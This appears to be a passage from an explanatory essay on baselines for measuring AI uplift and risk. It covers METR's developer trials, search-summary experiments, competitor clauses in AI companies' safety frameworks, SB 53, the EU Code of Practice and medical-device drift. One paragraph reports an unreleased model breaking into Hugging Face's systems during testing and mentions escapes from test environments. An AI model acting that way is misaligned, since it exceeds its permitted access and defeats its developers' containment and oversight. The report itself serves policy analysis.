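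Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Without the no-AI tasks, METR would have had only these estimates, which were wrong by about 40 percentage points.

Programmers mostly followed the ban on AI in the control condition. METR found three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 screen recordings. The measured slowdown applies to the models of early 2025 and to large, mature projects that the programmers knew very well. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and cleaning up its work. Becker and colleagues warned against assuming that AI slows programmers down in general.

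METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and called them unreliable. The ten returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The newcomers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

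By then, many programmers were using AI agents, which can carry out a whole task with little supervision. More people declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR (2026) also learned that 30 to 50% of participants were leaving some of their tasks out of the study. One left out tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some people.

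In an invented example, a programmer has six tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and four that take five hours each without it and one hour each with it. All ten would take 32 hours without AI and 16 with it, a saving of half. If the programmer keeps the last four out of the trial, the trial will show no saving.

Random assignment is still fair for the tasks that remain, so the estimate is correct for those tasks but misleading about the others. Abandoning a task after it has been assigned is worse, because it undoes the balance between the two conditions. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If people abandon the slowest of these tasks, working without AI looks faster than it is. Agents also made time harder to record, since programmers often did other things while an agent ran.

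METR thinks that AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, but it considers its data very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an independent reanalysis from 2026, puts METR's overall estimate at a 6% speedup. This rises to 20% under assumptions that deliberately favor AI about the missing people and tasks. The 20% figure gives some idea of how much the trial could have missed, though the reanalysis does not present it as a best guess.

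### What METR tried instead

In February 2026, METR listed six possible approaches without settling on one. It could run shorter experiments with better pay, give everyone the same task, or assign each person to work entirely with or without AI. This last option would stop people from holding back tasks, but would give those who like AI even more reason not to take part. The other three options were to use records of ordinary work, questionnaires, or tests of AI working alone.

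METR (2026) had already tried using records. A language model read 5,305 transcripts of sessions in which seven METR employees used the coding agent Claude Code, and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the work without AI. By this estimate, AI made the employees 1.5 to 13 times as fast on that work. METR treats these figures as a rough upper bound, partly because people used the agent for tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

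If AI lets a researcher build a chart in one hour instead of ten, it saves nine hours on that chart, but without AI the researcher might have spent one hour on something more useful. METR (2026) therefore separates the speedup on tasks people would have done without AI, the speedup on tasks they choose once they have it, and the change in the value of their work. Epoch AI, which estimated the effort behind OpenAI's Codex software, likewise warns that estimates of "no AI" time overstate the gain.

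Researchers can use questionnaires to ask about value directly. In a METR (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the increase in value were 1.4 to 2 times. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered how wrong the programmers had been in the first trial.

In November 2026, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* described a pilot in which every participant had eight hours to make the same program run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, so participants could not hold back tasks and did not have to give up AI. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

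This design avoids the recruitment problem by using an older model as the baseline. The pilot gives evidence of how much Fable 5 helps compared with Opus 4.6, but not of how much either model helps compared with no AI. If another trial had found that people worked 1.5 times as fast with Opus 4.6 as without AI, researchers could multiply that by the pilot's 1.8 to estimate that people work 2.7 times as fast with Fable 5 as without AI. But this works only if the people and tasks in the two trials are similar, and the estimate would include the errors from both.

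### Fields where AI has become routine

The same difficulties are likely to arise in other professions once AI becomes part of normal work. Radiologists may decline to join a trial that takes away their AI software, or submit only easy scans. The trial would then leave out the people and cases that benefit most from AI. It would also cost more to run as the work done without AI takes up a larger share of participants' time.

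People may also lose skills they no longer practice, so a control group that gives up AI may perform worse than it would have if AI had never arrived. In the colonoscopy study described earlier, doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became routine. Suppose the rate with AI is 30%. A trial run now would show a gain of 7.6 percentage points, but only 1.6 of these would be an improvement on the doctors' original rate. If AI caused the decline, the other 6 points would only make up for that loss.

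Researchers should therefore run trials with a no-AI group before a profession comes to depend on AI, and publish the control group's results in enough detail for later studies to use. Once the profession depends on AI, they may have to compare people who adopted it at different times. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 companies that began using AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the companies' software output rose by less, partly because reviewing the code took longer. METR's trials of individual tasks could not have measured this company-wide bottleneck. However, the companies chose when to adopt the tools, so early adopters' output may have been changing at a different rate anyway. The method also needs some companies that have not yet adopted the tools, and these will become scarce.

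Eventually, researchers may have only the past to use as a baseline. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compared the company's progress with its own earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Without a comparison group, it had to consider other causes one at a time, such as faster growth in computing power. The estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

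### What "internet only" means now

In 2024, Google began putting AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, on many of its results pages. An "internet-only" control group may now see AI on a large share of its searches unless researchers prevent it. Trials have handled this differently. METR's first trial allowed search engines with AI features even on tasks where it banned other AI. Active Site blocked the summaries along with the chatbots, and AISI gave the control group in its political knowledge trial a search engine without AI features.

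Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the effect of removing Google's AI summaries from search results. In January 2026, they recruited more than 1,000 Americans who installed a Chrome extension. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension hid the summaries for two weeks and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. They call this second group the control group because the experiment tests the removal of AI.

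Summaries appeared, or would have appeared, on about 42% of searches. Hiding them raised clicks on unpaid links to other websites from 0.38 to 0.61 per search and cut the share of searches without such a click from 72% to 54%. People in both groups searched about equally often and were equally satisfied with the results. More than 95% in each group said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

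Researchers can therefore remove the summaries without disrupting people's work or making it obvious which group they are in. But people who visit 60% more pages per search are looking things up differently, so control groups with and without summaries are different baselines. Agarwal and Sen measured clicks and satisfaction rather than accuracy, so their experiment can't show which control group would do better on a health question or a biology task. The difference probably also depends on the questions, because summaries don't appear for every search. Another study that Agarwal and Sen cite found them on 67% of a selected list of searches.

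A third group had to use AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for all their searches. Many of these people uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, and those who stayed were less satisfied than the other groups. Researchers may find it hard to keep people in a condition that is far from what they would choose, whether that means working without AI, as with METR's programmers, or searching only with it.

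Most people who lack a new chatbot can still read Google's AI summaries or open another free chatbot, so few are limited to search without AI. The Chrome extension did not stop participants from opening another chatbot. A company that wants to know what its new model adds today should let the control group use both summaries and other chatbots. A control group without summaries is still useful for estimating what AI as a whole has added since about 2023, although some of the pages participants read will now contain AI-written text. It also represents people who go straight to a website they trust, as many did in the Oxford health trial.

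A trial with two control groups could measure how much a chatbot adds to plain search and to search with AI summaries, which most people now use. If people answered 40% of questions correctly with plain search, 50% when they also saw AI summaries, and 60% with the new chatbot, the chatbot would add 20 percentage points over plain search but only 10 over search with summaries. Reporting either figure alone as uplift over "the internet" would mislead readers who had the other kind of search in mind.

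### Cost and timing

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and needed a team of four for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. At the same cost per person, a trial large enough to detect a doubling of the control group's success rate would cost about $8 million. Righetti writes in his post for METR that most costs are fixed, so the true figure would probably be lower. He considers a shortage of people who can run such trials a bigger obstacle than money.

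AI companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they can't run an eight-week trial on each one. Righetti proposes large trials about twice a year, perhaps with pooled funding from the companies. Between trials, companies would test each new model on benchmarks and use the trial results to interpret what the scores mean for real users.

Suppose that in two trials, a model scoring 50% on a benchmark raises novices' success by 2 points and a model scoring 70% raises it by 10. Companies might then estimate that a new model scoring 60% would add about 6 points. But new models tend to score higher than those already tested, so companies would mostly have to guess how much these models raise success. Two trials a year would also produce few results, and each could be as uncertain as Active Site's.

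Testing several models in each trial would help, and Righetti says that adding a model is straightforward once researchers have recruited the participants. Each model would still need enough users for a reliable result. Including the same older model in every trial would help separate improvements in the models from improvements in people's ability to use them, provided its developer kept that version available. With these additions, regular trials would clearly improve on benchmarks alone, even if they gave only a rough idea of what benchmark scores mean.

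The proposal depends on a company being able to tighten a model's safeguards if a trial finds a dangerous effect after release. A company that runs the model on its own computers can do this, and Righetti wants companies to develop the tighter safeguards in advance because they can take months to build. A company can't change copies that people have already downloaded, so a trial of an open model would have to finish before release to do much to prevent harm.

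## Baselines in company safety frameworks and in law

Most large AI companies publish a safety framework, which sets out in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards the company would then add. Thirteen organizations had one by October 2025, according to Williams and colleagues. Under a framework, the company usually compares a new model with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide whether the extra safeguards apply. For example, a model may help novices far more than the internet of 2023 did, but hardly more than a rival's chatbot already on sale.

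### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Chen and Alaga, 2025) reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about whether they use a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, or a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper warns that if developers move toward post-AI baselines, each model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

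Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new release multiplies the yearly risk of some catastrophe by 1.2.

| Release | Risk compared with the previous release | Risk compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 5 | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 8 | 1.2 times | 4.3 times |

If developers had agreed to add safeguards once risk rose by half, they would have to add them at the third release under a pre-AI baseline, but never under a post-AI baseline. Each 20% increase is also larger in absolute terms than the one before. If the risk started at 1 in 1,000 per year, the first release would add 0.2 in 1,000 and the eighth about 0.7 in 1,000.

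The post-AI figure is still useful to the developer of the eighth model, because withholding the model would only reduce the risk from 4.3 times the original level to 3.6 times. A government deciding whether AI as a whole has become too dangerous needs the 4.3 figure. Chen and Alaga recommend that developers say which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The last recommendation is the hardest to follow because no single company controls the total.

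Koessler and colleagues point out two further ambiguities. A baseline that includes current AI may or may not include the company's own earlier models. It also may or may not include competitors' models that don't exist yet. If it does, each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. For example, two companies might each have a dangerous model ready. If each predicts that the other will release within a month, concludes that its own release would change little, and so releases, both predictions come true.

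### What six companies wrote

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The table summarizes the versions in force in October 2025.

| Company | Version | Comparison with other models or tools |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | May lower safeguards if a competitor passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
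| OpenAI | April 2025 | May adjust safeguards if another developer's dangerous model lacks comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | May adjust security if publicly available models are about as capable and less secure |
| Meta | February 2025 | Asks whether a catastrophe would happen without "this particular model" |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Counts help beyond current tools, including models anyone can download |
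| Amazon | February 2025 | Counts help beyond public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

Amazon's wording is the closest to a non-AI baseline, but "existing tools" could include other companies' models. Google DeepMind went further in February 2025, saying that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September, though it still said in the new version that some safeguards have much less social value if only one company uses them.

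Meta's test has a loophole if read literally. Suppose two companies release equally capable models on the same day, and either would be enough for a terrorist group to carry out an attack. If one model were unavailable, the group could use the other, so neither would meet Meta's "critical" threshold, even though the attack would be impossible without at least one of them. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

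Some frameworks used both kinds of baseline. To decide whether a model could help people with basic scientific training make weapons, and therefore needed stronger safeguards, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) compared full access to the model with a fixed baseline of "2023-level online resources". It assumed that the attackers had funding and up to a year. The policy acknowledged in a footnote that the comparison was hard to make in practice, but said a fixed date would show how much risk current models were creating. The competitor clause, in another footnote, added a moving baseline that could let Anthropic weaken its safeguards again.

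OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly included both a test of whether a model gave novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021 and a section on marginal risk that allowed for competitors' models.

### Anthropic's revision in 2026

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, mentioned loosening restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. The competitor clause of 2024 and 2025 was broader. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and made competitors' behavior central to it.

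Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July update of that rewrite, gives as the reason that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone.

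According to the new policy, the old one committed Anthropic to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. This slightly overstates the old commitment, which already had an exception in the footnote about lowering safeguards. The change is still large, because that exception is now part of the policy's main reasoning.

The new version also adds checks that the footnote lacked. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and analyze the absolute risk that remains for each threat after its safeguards. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers, it must also explain:

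- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors';
- how that comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits there are in continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must both approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it by themselves. Outsiders will be able to see when Anthropic relies on the comparison, unless it redacts the relevant passages.

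One of the thresholds, for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, still has a fixed baseline. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to do what would "otherwise" require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. According to a footnote, "otherwise" could mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This baseline includes AI, since GPT-4 came out that year, but it doesn't change when a competitor releases a more dangerous model. The threshold for known weapons no longer includes a comparison date.

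The policy also promises to delay development of "highly capable" models in some cases, depending on Anthropic's competitors. These are models that could replace Anthropic's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. Neither promise applies if one careless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to cut corners would be strongest.

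Anthropic can still choose to stop in that situation. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026, so that safety measures could keep up. However, a company can end a voluntary pause more easily than one its policy requires.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives the February rewrite qualified support, arguing that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. It adds that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react. That seems right. A promise that Anthropic would have broken under pressure protected nobody, but a competitor can now cite Anthropic's reasoning when it weakens its own commitments.

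### OpenAI's clause and its changes in 2026

OpenAI's clause from April 2025 had stricter conditions than Anthropic's footnote of the same period. OpenAI could adjust its safeguards only if it had rigorously confirmed that another developer's model was dangerous and lacked comparable protection. It also had to judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they were stronger.

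In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes two events behind the decision. OpenAI had found that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks, and during testing another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the critical level. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, which the company said required stronger safeguards.

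The breach shows why a competitor clause is a poor fit for some risks. An escape from OpenAI's test environments is just as harmful when another company's models also escape from theirs. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and says it is working on a framework for such practices. How useful these arguments are will depend largely on whether they must show that the risk is low, or only that it is no higher than elsewhere.

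### Whether matching a competitor leaves the total risk unchanged

Anthropic and OpenAI have defended competitor clauses by arguing that safeguards achieve little if an equally capable model lacks them. If anyone can get help with a weapon from model B, making model A refuse mostly inconveniences A's legitimate users. Safeguards can also be expensive, and a company that pays for them may lose customers to rivals that don't. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of its most advanced work.

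Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for a company to lower its safeguards against misuse without raising the total risk. Attackers must know about the other dangerous model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. An attacker may know only the most famous chatbot, or may struggle to run a downloaded model. Two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either alone.

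An invented example shows how much the first two conditions matter. Suppose 100 people would attempt an attack, each with a 1% chance of success alone and a 3% chance with an unprotected model. If 60 of them know about company B's unprotected model and can use it, the expected number of successes is 2.2. Company A then drops its safeguards, and the other 40 start using A's model because it is the one they know. The expected number rises to 3, an increase of more than a third. It would have stayed the same only if all 100 had already been able to use B's model.

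The argument is even weaker for accidental harms. A chatbot that reinforces delusions or gives bad advice about suicide harms its own users, so the total harm depends on how many people use each product. Suppose company A has 100 million users and company B has 20 million, and that a chatbot seriously harms 10 users per million each year without safeguards and 1 per million with them. If only A has safeguards, there are 300 cases a year. If A drops its safeguards to match B, there are 1,200, of which 1,000 are among A's users.

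Loss of control raises a different problem because several companies could each cause it independently. Under *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that with three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from one of them should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. Another replied with a hypothetical case of three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 99.2%. Without the third developer it would be 96%, so the third adds only 3.2 percentage points, about one thirty-first of the total.

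Small risks nearly add up, as in the earlier case of two models that each carry a 1% risk. Comparing a company with its competitors therefore discounts almost none of its risk when all their risks are small. If all the risks are enormous, the company looks nearly harmless because the others would probably cause the catastrophe anyway. A measure that discounts more of a company's risk as all companies become more dangerous is a bad basis for decisions about this kind of risk.

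The post compares AI developers to biology laboratories that alter viruses. A laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic should not be reassured to learn that others are just as careless. Williams and colleagues say that biosecurity sometimes uses marginal reasoning, since one more laboratory working on a virus that many others already handle may add little risk. But those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight, which AI companies did not have.

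#### How a company would know

A company may be unable to tell when matching a competitor's safeguards would be harmless. It would have to judge whether the competitor's model is dangerous, whether that model has weaker safeguards, and whether lowering its own safeguards would leave the total risk roughly the same. If it had an independent 80% chance of getting each judgment right, it would get all three right only about half the time.

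Companies struggle with the first judgment even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025, it was still unsure whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. Anthropic had full access to the model, while a competitor would have to rely on published test results, which may be incomplete or exaggerated. Safeguards are often harder to judge from outside because companies keep some of them secret. Commercial pressure could also bias every uncertain judgment in the same direction. Joint testing would help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have evaluated each other's models at least once.

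#### Sudden and gradual decline

Even with perfect information, the industry's standards could still fall. Suppose four companies block 99% of dangerous requests and a fifth blocks 50%. If the four followed OpenAI's condition, which requires staying more protective than the other developer, each could in principle drop to 51%, provided it judged that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI wrote its condition to prevent such a race, and it does stop companies from falling below the least protective one, but they can still come close to matching it.

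Decline can also be gradual, as in the example of the eight releases, and people may then not notice it. According to Williams and colleagues, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, has warned that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep". The Forum suggested common practices, but what they should include remains unclear. Ziosi and colleagues add that the increase in risk across the industry may go undetected when companies share no baseline.

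Competition might also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. He writes that other companies then become much more interested in those practices. He has an obvious interest in promoting this account, but recruits and customers probably give companies some reason to compete on safety. He also admits that commercial pressure toward weaker standards is "very real", and he proposes legislation to set limits for everyone.

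### California's SB 53

California has used something close to a pre-AI baseline in its law on advanced AI, SB 53, signed in September 2025. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve particular kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. The definition leaves out risks from information that is already publicly accessible in a "substantially similar form" from "a source other than a foundation model". (A foundation model is a broadly trained AI model that can do many tasks, such as the models behind chatbots.)

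A developer can therefore point to a textbook or a website but not to a competitor's chatbot, which closes the loophole in Meta's test. If ten chatbots give the same dangerous instructions and no other source does, the exclusion applies to none of them.

The exclusion puts the "just google it" argument of 2023 into law, at least for plain facts. How it applies to help that saves people time is less clear. It probably covers a model that repeats a published paragraph, but a model that works out why a particular experiment failed has produced something no website contains. The baseline also has no fixed date, so it changes as the web does. If someone posts a chatbot's answer on a blog, a court might have to decide whether the blog counts as a source other than a foundation model.

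SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" has a limited effect on what companies may release. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them choose their own thresholds and safeguards. A company can therefore have a competitor clause as long as it publishes the clause and follows it. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic says its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and that it deals with SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents. A company can thus measure a model against one baseline to comply with the law and another to make its own decisions.

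### The European Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary set of rules that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Its security rules, which are meant to prevent theft of a model's weights, let a developer compare its model with other companies' models. The developer doesn't have to follow these rules for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

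This is one of the better uses of a post-AI baseline. A thief who can break into an AI company surely knows about free models and can run them, so the conditions on awareness and switching costs are likely to hold. The thief might still gain something by combining the two models, but much less than from stealing a stronger one. Williams and colleagues think it is less clear whether the EU's rules allow the same reasoning about safeguards against harmful use.

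For those safeguards, the Code instead compares the new model with a reference model. A developer can do less testing, for example by skipping independent outside evaluators, if its model is "similarly safe or safer". The new model must not introduce materially different dangers, must score no higher than the reference model on relevant capability tests, and must have no known differences that could be expected to raise the risk. The developer also needs to know the reference model well, including how it works and what safeguards it has, so a competitor's closed model would rarely qualify.

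The reference model must normally have passed the full assessment itself. This ties the comparison to a judgment about absolute risk, much as French tram builders can rely only on a reference system that the state accepts. The limit on test scores also prevents the drift in the earlier example, because a model 20% more dangerous than the last would not qualify. But the Code also accepts reference models released before its publication, which did not have to pass its assessment, provided there is no other good reason to think their risks are unacceptable.

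### Drift in medical devices

American regulators have used a similar arrangement for medical devices since 1976. Most devices of moderate risk have reached the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which a manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The two devices must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the older one and raises no different questions of safety. Clearance often doesn't require a clinical trial.

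The older device, called the predicate, may have been cleared by comparison with a still older one. Some of these chains of comparisons lead back to products sold before 1976, which the FDA had never reviewed for safety and effectiveness. Small differences between successive devices can add up to a large difference between the first and the last, and nobody may have tested the combined changes on patients.

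Metal-on-metal hip implants are the best-known example. The FDA cleared DePuy's ASR total hip system as equivalent to earlier implants without requiring a clinical trial. In 2010, DePuy recalled its ASR implants worldwide because too many patients needed a second operation. By then, surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of them.

FDA rules give some protection against drift. A manufacturer can't use a predicate that the agency has removed from the market or that a court has found to be adulterated or misbranded. But a voluntary recall doesn't disqualify a device, so a new product can still gain clearance by comparison with one that failed. If a novel device has no suitable predicate, the manufacturer has to show directly that the device is reasonably safe and effective.

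The device system is nevertheless stricter than a competitor clause. A regulator checks each comparison, and the predicate must be legally on sale for the same purpose. AI companies have mostly made their own comparisons, sometimes with models whose safeguards they can't inspect. New AI models also tend to gain abilities, such as operating a computer unaided, that make them less like their predecessors. The drift among devices would probably have been worse if regulators had let manufacturers choose their own predicates and judge equivalence themselves.

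The hip implants suggest a practical safeguard for AI rules that rely on reference models. Regulators could require a full assessment every few generations, measured against a baseline from a fixed date and a limit on total risk, even when each model passes the comparison with the one before. In the eight-release example, a check at every fourth release would have shown that the risk had doubled by the fourth, before it reached 4.3 times its original level at the eighth.
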